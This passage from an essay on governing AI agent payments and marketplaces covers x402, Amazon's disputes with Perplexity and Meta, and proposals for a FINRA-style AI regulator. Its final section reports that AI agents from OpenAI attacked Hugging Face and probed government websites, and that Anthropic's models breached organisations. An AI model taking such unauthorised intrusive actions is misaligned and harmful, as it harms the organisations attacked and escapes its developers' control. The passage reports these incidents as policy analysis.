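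This difficulty doesn't explain why large, well-known sites survived. A Valve employee could sell a skin on such a site and see which Steam account collected it. Valve's letters in 2016 also persuaded some sites to close, and it could have sent them before the scandal. Valve may plausibly have been unable to stop small gambling sites that quickly replace their accounts. But it seems more likely to me that Valve tolerated the big cash markets that advertise openly than that it couldn't stop them, though the direct evidence for this is mostly allegations that no court has tested.

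Valve's internal records could help show whether it was unable to stop the trade outside Steam or tolerated it. If Valve locked thieves' bots within days but left cash markets' bots alone for months when they were just as easy to find, inability would be a poor explanation. The records might also show why the company rejected or delayed stricter limits on trading. A forecast that key sales would fall would suggest toleration, while tests showing that the limits locked out thousands of honest players would support Valve's account.

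Sales figures would help less. A fall in key sales after Valve introduced the cooldown would suggest that easy resale had been raising demand, but a company can profit from outside trade that it is honestly trying to stop. Outsiders can't get most of this evidence unless Valve publishes it or a court orders Valve to hand it over. According to Mondaq, New York's case already draws on some of Valve's internal communications.

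## Who sets the rules for AI agents that pay and trade today

Valve could lock gambling sites out because skins moved only between accounts on its own servers. No single operator oversees AI agents that pay through x402, an open standard for web payments, because several companies each handle part of a payment. A foundation looks after the standard but seems to have no power to punish people who misuse it. Amazon does control its own market. It has tried to keep other companies' shopping agents out, and is still in court over how far it can use the law to do so.

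### A foundation that looks after a standard

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, created x402 in 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new body, the x402 Foundation, had begun work with 40 members. Its 17 premier members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Coinbase. Most of the other 23 are smaller blockchain and payment organisations.

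The x402 Foundation manages how the standard develops. According to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*, the foundation handles business governance and funding, while anyone may contribute to the technical work. Neither this description nor the launch announcement mentions licensing sellers, inspecting payments, or fining anyone.

Even expulsion would achieve little, because x402 is open source and a company could keep using the standard after leaving the foundation. FINRA, by contrast, can end a broker's career because Congress made membership compulsory. Joining the foundation is voluntary. Microsoft was on the list of early supporters that the Linux Foundation published in April, but it isn't among the 40 members announced in July.

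The foundation could still affect enforcement through the design of the standard. For example, it could add a field that identifies the paying agent's owner, so that sellers and wallet companies could refuse agents whose owners they had banned. But the foundation couldn't make anyone fill in or check the field, and its members might not want it to try. Many of them earn money from payments, blockchains or cloud computing, so they probably gain when agents spend more.

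### Who could refuse a payment

Suppose an agent wants weather data that costs two cents. It asks the seller's server for the data, and the server replies with the price and the address to pay. The agent signs a transfer, usually of USDC on Coinbase's Base network. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator confirms the transfer on the blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, and the server releases the data. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) explains that this takes seconds and doesn't require an account with the seller.

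Closing accounts was the main penalty available to Linden Lab and Valve, and it doesn't work on an agent that pays without an account. The seller can refuse the agent's money but may have no contract to enforce. Several other parties could also stop the payment, including the company that deployed the agent. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* describes a recent change to MCP, a standard that connects AI assistants to outside tools. The change lets a company's network equipment see which tool an agent is calling without reading the whole message, which should make it easier to count or block calls to paid tools.

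| Party | What it could refuse | How an owner might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Company that deploys the agent | Calls to paid tools | An employee could run the agent elsewhere |
| Wallet provider | Funding or signing the payment | Use another wallet |
| Seller | Delivering the data or service | Return with a new wallet, or buy elsewhere |
| Facilitator | Confirming the payment | Find a seller that uses another facilitator |
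| Stablecoin issuer | Redeeming tokens, if it can freeze them | Pay in another stablecoin |
| x402 Foundation | Nothing in an individual payment | Not needed |

Any of the first five could act quickly, but none can keep an owner out of the whole system on its own. As in the problem of the tenth platform, a blocked owner can turn to an alternative, but here alternatives exist at every stage of a single payment.

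Mastercard is building a service, Agent Pay for Machines, that would bring more of the stages under one company. In October 2026 it gave developers early access to the service, which was still a pilot. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency asked an agent to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agent bought social media research from one provider and eight images from another. It made nine payments, all within a budget the agency had approved. BVNK, which Mastercard bought in August, acted as the agent's wallet and handled settlement.

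A budget limits what the agency can lose, but it doesn't limit the damage to others. If 10,000 agents with budgets of $50 each react to the same false signal, they can spend $500,000 between them in a few minutes. Mastercard could try to spot such a pattern across many wallets, but an individual owner couldn't.

Sellers in Mastercard's system can choose to receive ordinary money, so value may leave the agent economy with every purchase. Because a payment can also be a withdrawal, an operator can't slow withdrawals during a crash just by restricting one exchange desk. Anyone who wanted to slow them would have to slow payments too, including useful ones. Mastercard's system is much closer to the permeable economy that Tomašev and colleagues expected by default than to the sandbox they recommended.

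Mastercard can also let sellers collect signed payment vouchers and redeem them later in batches. The delay would give a wallet provider time to investigate before any money moved. But the seller would already have delivered the goods, so someone would have to decide whether the seller or the wallet provider would take the loss on a suspicious voucher.

### How much agents are paying

Coinbase reported more than 160 million payments by agents on its Base network in June 2026, according to International Business Times. That is about 37 million a week. Independent figures for earlier months are far lower. HODL FM's *Big tech backs x402 open payment protocol* (2026), citing the data company Dune Analytics, reports that x402 transactions peaked at 13.7 million in one week of November 2025, then fell steeply. In early 2026 the weekly number ranged from about 29,000 to 1.1 million.

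Coinbase's figure would therefore mean that weekly payments rose to at least 34 times their level in early 2026. That is possible, since the big payment companies joined in between, but Coinbase and Dune may have counted different things. Coinbase benefits from a high number, and the Dune figures can't show whether the rise happened because they end around April.

The number of payments agents make is a poor guide to the risk, because a program that pays a tenth of a cent per search can make a million payments for $1,000. To judge whether a failure could spread to the ordinary economy, a supervisor would need to know how much money agents move, how many businesses depend on that money, and how many agents would react the same way to the same event.

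### A marketplace where agents hire agents

On 30 June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened OKX AI, a marketplace where AI agents can find, hire and pay one another. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports that 50 early service providers had tried it privately. Developers can connect agents built with common tools and don't need an ordinary OKX account.

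That makes joining easier, but it may also weaken bans. If OKX bars an agent whose owner has no account, the owner could return with another agent and a new wallet unless OKX checks identities. OKX plans to build security and anti-fraud checks into the system, which might include identity checks.

The marketplace also gives agents lasting reputations, which an owner loses if the agent is banned. Suppose an agent with a good record earns $300 a month more than a new one, and a replacement needs six months to build the same record. A ban then costs the owner about $1,800. That should deter a $500 fraud, if OKX is likely to catch it, but not a $5,000 one. The threat of a ban protects people who aren't customers only if the reputation system records harm to them.

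OKX has some reason to make leaving the marketplace easy. Its main business is trading cryptocurrency, so people who want to exchange tokens they earned in the marketplace are potential customers. OKX could therefore earn money inside the marketplace and again when people exchange their tokens. That would give it good reason to stop fraud that scares customers away, but less reason to ask where a customer's tokens came from.

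As of June, OKX had recently received $200m from Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. The investment doesn't place OKX AI under the rules that govern a stock exchange.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about whether an operator can exclude an agent that a customer has chosen to use. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity not to let Perplexity's AI products use the Amazon store. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity had agreed to a similar request earlier, but its AI products began using the store again when it released Comet. Perplexity also declined to have the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it.

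Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop entering Amazon customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. She reasoned, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), that Amazon had not authorised this access and that a customer's permission didn't change that. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order about a week later.

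On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its decision depended on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when a user asks the assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon directly; the user's own browser does that.

The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced", so in their view it was the user who had entered Amazon's site. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

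The court said it was not creating a general legal system for AI agents. An agent that contacts a shop from its developer's servers might get a different result, so a developer can improve its legal position by moving one step onto the customer's computer, even though the risk to the shop may be much the same. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the decision left it very unclear when the company behind an agent is responsible for what the agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

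Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that a judge had dismissed parts of the new complaint but allowed Amazon to continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which it must still prove.

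The Chicago Board of Trade needed 25 years to win a dependable remedy against outsiders who used its prices, while Amazon won one in four months and lost it within five. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, since the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its decision didn't affect them. In an older dispute, LinkedIn also failed to use the hacking law to stop hiQ, a company collecting data from its site. But a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles, and the case ended with a permanent ban and a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

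### Blocking Meta's shopping agent

A contract is less useful against an agent's developer if only the customer has accepted it. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had launched that month. Shoppers who sent it to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed." Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that all of Amazon's complaints were about Meta, but the contract binds the shopper. Amazon could close the shopper's account, but it would lose a customer over another company's software.

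Blocking Muse on its servers was a better option for Amazon than enforcing its contract, because Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits and refuse to serve them without going to court. But Meta had designed Muse to use an ordinary browser so that its visits would look like the customer's own activity. If Meta makes the agent harder to recognise, Amazon will have to look for subtler signs and will probably block some people by mistake.

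Amazon said it blocked Muse because Meta hadn't told it the agent would use the store, and because Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and ignoring the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. If that is true, it answers part of the objection about login details, but Amazon would have to take Meta's word for it.

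### Security or advertising

The security argument for excluding agents is reasonable. An agent that can log in and spend money can do a lot of damage if a criminal takes control of it, and Amazon may have to handle the refunds and complaints. In its request to the Ninth Circuit, Amazon described such agents as "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A shop that can't tell an agent from a person will also find it harder to recognise fraud.

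Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon really wanted to promote its own AI tools and keep showing people advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon does have a financial reason to prefer human shoppers. Suppose, for illustration, that it earns $3 from selling an item and another $1 from the advertisements a person sees before buying it. If an agent buys the item and nobody sees the advertisements, Amazon earns only $3 and would need a third more sales to make up the difference. SiliconANGLE suggests that tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be at risk.

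Meta also has an interest in advertising. It says that how people use Muse can affect the advertisements they see, so a customer who prefers Muse isn't necessarily avoiding advertising, and Amazon and Meta may partly be competing to learn what shoppers want.

By Zhang and Xu's reasoning, the block alone doesn't show Amazon's main reason for it. How Amazon treats agents that identify themselves is better evidence. Amazon uses a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages of its website they may read. In September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, the file made the whole site off limits to 99 named agents, including GoogleAgent-Shopping. Amazon may therefore refuse an agent permission even if it identifies itself.

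This weakens the argument that Amazon objects mainly to agents that hide. Amazon could still have other security concerns about the named agents, and it openly claims a right to refuse even agents that behave well. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But an agent also resembles an assistant whom a customer sends to the shop. The Ninth Circuit saw Comet as something like that assistant, and much of the wider disagreement depends on which comparison people accept.

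Amazon's policy also gives developers a reason to hide their agents. If identifying an agent only makes it easier to block, an honest developer loses customers to a less honest one. Zhang and Xu's certification scheme would give both a reason to identify their agents. The scheme would not protect agents that bypass security or ignore a customer's decision to withdraw permission. Perplexity might not qualify, since Amazon alleges that Comet kept shopping after Amazon tried to block it by technical means.

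Zhang and Xu also argue that the best rule depends on the platform. Excluding agents is easier to justify on platforms such as social networks, where an agent could expose other people's private information. In an online shop, the customer who chose the agent bears more of the risk, so the case for a right of entry is somewhat stronger, although fraud still hurts sellers and the platform.

### When the platform has agents of its own

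Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* at the research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, which has not adopted it as policy. The report divides systems of AI agents into three tiers according to who can control them. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

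A company that uses agents only inside its own business can inspect and stop all of them. If it sends one to a marketplace such as OKX AI, it can still limit that agent's budget and permissions, but it depends on the marketplace's shared rules to restrain other agents. An agent that buys data from strangers through x402 may share no rules with them beyond the technical standard.

Amazon and Perplexity in effect disagree about which tier they are in. Amazon treats its store as a private system it controls, while Perplexity treats it as a place any customer's software may visit. Sorting systems into tiers won't resolve that dispute, because the companies must first agree, or a court must decide, who may set the rules.

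The shared tier also becomes harder to govern if the company that runs the marketplace has its own agents there. It is difficult to treat such a company as just another participant bound by the common rules, because it can have advantages that ordinary participants lack. In May 2026, for example, Amazon put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar, where it appears by default (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026)). Amazon also wrote the terms that exclude Muse, runs the servers that detect it, and profits if shoppers use Alexa instead.

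Some of the difference in treatment is justified, because a shopper who uses Alexa doesn't have to give an Amazon password to another company. But Amazon alone decides how much that matters. The problem can get much worse when an operator secretly exempts its own trader from the rules, as FTX did. If a platform runs agents in its own market, the agreed rules would have to cover those agents specifically, and someone outside the platform would have to compare how it treats them with how it treats others. The SEC insisted on this kind of outside examination for the Pacific Exchange's affiliated broker.

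Reid and colleagues assume that the people behind the agents follow the agreed rules, and they don't examine what happens when someone breaks them. This is sensible for a report about failures between agents, but it leaves out owners who secretly pay each other by bank transfer outside the platform, which matters for policing a boundary.

### What public regulators have issued

International Business Times reported in August 2026 that the US government had issued no rules for payments by AI agents, leaving the industry to set the standard. The companies involved are still subject to existing law. Under FinCEN's 2013 guidance, a company that exchanges stablecoins for dollars may have to register and keep records, whether a person or an agent starts the transaction. The guidance is much less useful for handling an agent's mistakes or deciding who should stop a crash that spreads across several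 platforms.

Regulators have moved a little on identity. Proof, a company that sells digital credentials, announced that in September 2026 FinCEN and federal banking regulators accepted that banks may, under certain conditions, use digital certificates and similar credentials to verify customers (PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*). As Proof describes it, the guidance covers how banks identify people and doesn't set rules for what agents may buy or whom they may pay.

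Proof used the announcement to launch x401, a standard that lets a website request information from an agent about who it represents and what that person approved. For example, when a shopper approves a $40 purchase on her phone, her digital wallet signs the details, and the agent gives the signed approval to the shop. If the agent changes the price to $400 or sends the money to someone else, the signature no longer matches, and the shop can refuse the payment.

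This would let a shop confirm that a real customer had approved a purchase without seeing her password, which would meet part of Amazon's objection to Muse. A platform could also use it to apply a ban to an agent's owner as well as the agent. But a valid signature shows only that the customer approved the payment. It would still be valid if she were knowingly paying for stolen data or moving credits as part of a private deal.

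Websites can also choose not to check identity. Proof can charge them for each identity claim they check, and an operator that earns money from anonymous customers may prefer not to pay. A regulator could require the check where agents' tokens are converted into ordinary money, since it already has some authority over the businesses there. National rules can change what those businesses offer. OKX stopped serving consumers in India in 2024 after regulatory changes, according to Ramesh, and now hopes that developer tools such as OKX AI will help it return.

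## Plans for a FINRA-style body run by AI companies

The US government left payments by AI agents to the industry, but for much of 2026 it discussed a regulator for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Several of those companies want a private body modelled on FINRA. Their plans cover how to test models and when to release them, but not the boundary of an agent economy. Still, if such a body existed, with expert staff and the largest AI companies as members, legislators might well ask it to police that boundary too.

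### From Google's paper to the White House Accord

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Any company that developed a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models, would become a member. The threshold could at first be 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, until there was a test of what a model can do. Members would publish their own safety rules, and outside auditors would check each year whether they had followed them. The company could respond with a plan for fixing any problems before the auditors sent their report confidentially to the FARO.

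A month later, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called for a body with more power. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests that companies begin by voluntarily submitting models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the danger grew.

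The heads of the other leading laboratories wanted different institutions. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator that could block a release from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a watchdog that would report to the SEC. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request. Both companies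 thought the government had overreacted. So the industry wanted predictable rules for its own benefit as well as for safety.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) explains the choice of the SEC by calling it the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. That claim seems too strong, since Google's examples include a body that regulates electricity grid reliability under a federal energy commission. Congress gave the SEC its authority to delegate for the securities industry, so binding AI companies would probably require a new law.

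The Treasury plan then lost momentum. In August the administration set up a voluntary process for evaluating new models, but Le360 (2026) reports that the administration didn't disclose how it worked. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that a draft executive order for a supervised body had failed to win enough support inside the administration.

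On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027 and would probably call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have no government oversight. These details come from unnamed people, and Stan's publication didn't verify them. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised President Trump against the idea.

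On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord creates no regulator. Each company promises to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its own board to oversee both. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

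| Plan | Funding | Board and oversight | Powers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO (June) | Industry | Independent and industry directors, under a federal agency | Set standards, receive audits | None specified |
| Hassabis's standards body (14 July) | Mostly industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight | Test models, coordinate a slowdown | Eventually, exclusion from the US market |
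| Treasury plan (reported 17 July) | Unclear | Reports to the SEC | Vet models' safety | Not disclosed |
| Standards Authority (reported 24 September) | Not disclosed | Board not disclosed, no government oversight | Set rules for testing and incident reports, certify auditors | Not disclosed |
| White House Accord (29 September) | No shared body to fund | A committee of each company's own board | Audit the company's own controls | None |

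Little had changed by the end of November. Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes federal policy as still largely voluntary and says that several bipartisan bills to require audits and incident reports have not yet become law. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas that people had suggested. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

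### Why testing models isn't enough

A safe model can still take part in a leak. Suppose a standards body tests a model for 30 days and finds nothing wrong. Two owners then privately agree to swap platform credits for cash, and each tells an agent built on that model to make the transfer. The agents comply. The owners have broken the platform's rules, but no test of the model would have revealed their agreement.

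Agents also don't need frontier models to send each other credits. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so an agent market could run entirely on models that his standards body never examined. Google thinks frontier models need a new regulator, but it would mostly use or amend existing law for "widely-deployed AI", which presumably includes payments by agents. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* criticizes Google for helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A regulator designed around cyberattacks and biological weapons would need very different powers to police the boundary of an agent economy.

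### What a boundary regulator would need

A FINRA-style body that polices the boundary would need different members from one run by AI companies, because the businesses that control what crosses the boundary are marketplaces, wallet companies and exchanges, many of which have never trained a model. Membership would also have to be a condition of trading, because the platform with the loosest controls has the most reason to stay out. Most leading AI companies already belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Lawfare points out that it lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight.

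One way to enforce membership would be to forbid exchanges from buying the credits of any platform that hadn't joined. Suppose a platform earns $6m a year that depends on owners being able to cash out, and membership would cost it $2m. Staying out would save the platform $2m, but under the ban it would also lose the $6m. Foreign exchanges could weaken the incentive to join by continuing to buy nonmembers' credits.

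The regulator would also need to know who is responsible for each agent. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law should provide infrastructure as well as rules. One of her examples is a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents.

The regulator would then need the transaction records of every member. Suppose A's agent gives B's agent 10,000 credits on one platform, and an hour later B's agent pays A's agent $80 on another for a translation worth $1. The first platform's records would show only a gift, and the second's only an overpriced translation. Someone with both sets of records and the owners' identities could see that A had probably sold the credits to B. If B paid by bank transfer instead, even this regulator would miss the sale unless a public authority could demand the bank's records.

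Google's plan would give auditors "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents". This would protect trade secrets and may be enough to check whether a company followed its own safety rules. But investigators looking for leaks can't always know in advance which records they will need. FINRA often searches exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data for anomalies and fraud, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

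Following up the alerts would take a lot of staff. Coinbase reported a rate of about 37 million payments a week for June. At that rate, a program that wrongly flagged one payment in 1,000 would produce 37,000 false alarms a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 150 full-time staff. The regulator could ignore tiny payments, but owners would then have a reason to split large transfers into tiny ones.

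The power to control withdrawals from the agent economy would be the hardest to design. The strongest penalty in Hassabis's plan is to keep a model off the American market, which would not stop credits that are already moving. During a crash, a boundary regulator might have to order every member exchange to limit withdrawals within minutes. A limit of $500 per owner, for example, would do less harm to honest people than a complete freeze. Because an x402 payment can also be a withdrawal, the order would have to cover wallets and payment companies too.

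An order like this could also ruin a business by mistake, or help one member at a rival's expense, so a public supervisor would need the power to overturn it quickly. The Alpine ruling on FINRA's expulsions suggests that American courts may require this. Congress could perhaps let a private body's emergency order take effect at once but expire after a day unless the supervisor confirmed it. No court has considered this arrangement for agent markets, and a day may be too long for a business that can't pay its suppliers.

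Google suggests that the departments of Commerce, the Treasury or Energy could supervise its FARO. For an economic perimeter, the Treasury would be a more natural choice than Energy, because its bureau FinCEN already regulates virtual-currency exchangers. The Standards Authority that the three companies are reportedly planning would have no public supervisor.

### Expertise, speed and money

Supporters of an AI self-regulator argue that it could hire better staff than a government agency and change its rules faster. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out that industry funding would let it pay market wages, a serious advantage in a field where experts can earn far more than civil servants. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) suggests that a self-regulator may suit AI because federal rulemaking is slow, even though the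 newspaper had published a case for abolishing self-regulators a year earlier.

The body may lose its speed advantage once it has real power. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the more a private regulator can bind people who never agreed to its rules, the more government supervision and fair procedure it needs. Those safeguards bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. A voluntary body that publishes safety tests could still act quickly, but one that decided who could trade or cash out would be more constrained.

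Another worry is that the industry would control its own regulator. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* replies that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a supervised self-regulator would give the government and outsiders a formal role in a public process. That may improve on lobbying, but a formal process can also serve the industry. Dealers controlled the NASD largely through its official committees.

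Graham Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute in 2026, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but argues from the experience of financial regulation that they can't replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*). The Nasdaq case supports him, because the SEC had to use subpoenas to expose what the NASD had chosen not to investigate. But the SEC had already supervised the NASD for decades by then, so a public supervisor is useful only if it actively checks the self-regulator's work.

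Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, are more open to a FINRA-style body but want to keep its funding separate from its rule-making. They compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them, so an agency that gave a low rating risked losing a customer. They recommend separating three jobs from the start: defining what counts as safe, building testing tools, and carrying out the tests. Industry money would pay for the shared tools but not for writing the standards.

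This division would suit an agent economy quite well. Platforms could pay for a shared system of transaction records, a body that takes no industry money could decide what may cross the boundary, and separate examiners could look for leaks. A platform that earns commission on suspicious transfers would have less influence over which transfers the rules forbid. The Cato Institute also opposes putting every function in one nominally private organisation, though it worries more about concentrated power than about conflicts of interest.

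The demands Nguyen and her co-authors make would be easier to meet on paper than in practice, because outside evaluators currently see models only when a company lets them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. An examiner of agent markets who also needed the platform's permission might lose access after the first unwelcome finding. Nguyen and her co-authors also warn that a certificate issued on one date is a poor guide to a system that keeps changing. A platform can change its exit fees or withdrawal limits overnight, so its regulator would need continuous access to its records.

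### A few companies writing the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he says he doesn't dispute the need for guardrails, only "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with these laboratories, so it has a stake in how the rules are written. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller companies were also unhappy with the government's August arrangement.

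Hassabis partly answers the objection by exempting startups whose models are below the frontier and giving open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption would be much harder to keep in an agent economy, because a boundary rule works only if it applies to everyone who trades. If compliance cost every company $3m a year, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company with $10bn in sales and 30% for one with $10m. The large company might therefore welcome an expensive rule. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to build a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

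Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to proceed without Congress. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to supply models to any marketplace that let owners cash out freely. Even if they were trying to prevent a crash, they would be competitors jointly refusing to deal with another business. The New York Stock Exchange lost the *Silver* case over a similar refusal, even though a federal statute required it to regulate its members. A private standards authority without such a statute would have a weaker defense.

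Le360 reports that even a body the industry created itself would need a law, partly to avoid accusations of collusion. The Accord could draw similar accusations because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. The companies could reduce the risk by publishing voluntary standards, but a marketplace operator that wanted to permit leaks would ignore them.

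Congress could grant an exemption, which would remove the legal risk but not the danger to competitors. In *Slippery slop*, Khan, a former chair of the FTC, opposes an exemption. She argues that laws on dangerous products, negligence and unfair business practices already apply to AI companies, and that Congress should add compulsory testing and independent supervision. Liability laws could also make operators pay for a larger share of the harm from a leak, but to win in court, a victim would still have to know about the loss and trace it to the operator.

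David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has also warned of an AI cartel. He thinks each company should act on its own, even if it is the only one to slow down.

### Disclosure and restraint after the summer's intrusions

OpenAI slowed down by itself for a time after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026.

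OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack before the end of July, fairly soon after learning of it. It published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as an outside investigation by the research organisation METR. This is some evidence of candour, though OpenAI would have had trouble staying silent because the victim had already announced the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The delay could mean that Anthropic was slow to notice the breaches, which better monitoring would help with, or slow to tell people, which a legal deadline for reporting would help with.

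Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to report critical incidents. But a company can report only the incidents it has found, so an operator that doesn't look closely at its agent market could meet every reporting deadline and still miss most of the leaks.

The pauses are stronger evidence of restraint because OpenAI lost time against its competitors, and no regulator had ordered it to stop. In August it announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September it paused training of its most capable models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

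OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. The victim of the July attack was a well-known company, the press followed the story closely, and the FTC was investigating the industry. Under the earlier model, OpenAI could expect to pay for a large share of the harm. An operator that tolerates a leak in an agent market may face much less pressure if thousands of people each lose a few dollars and never learn why. OpenAI also chose how long to pause, and said it would resume the training it stopped in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards.
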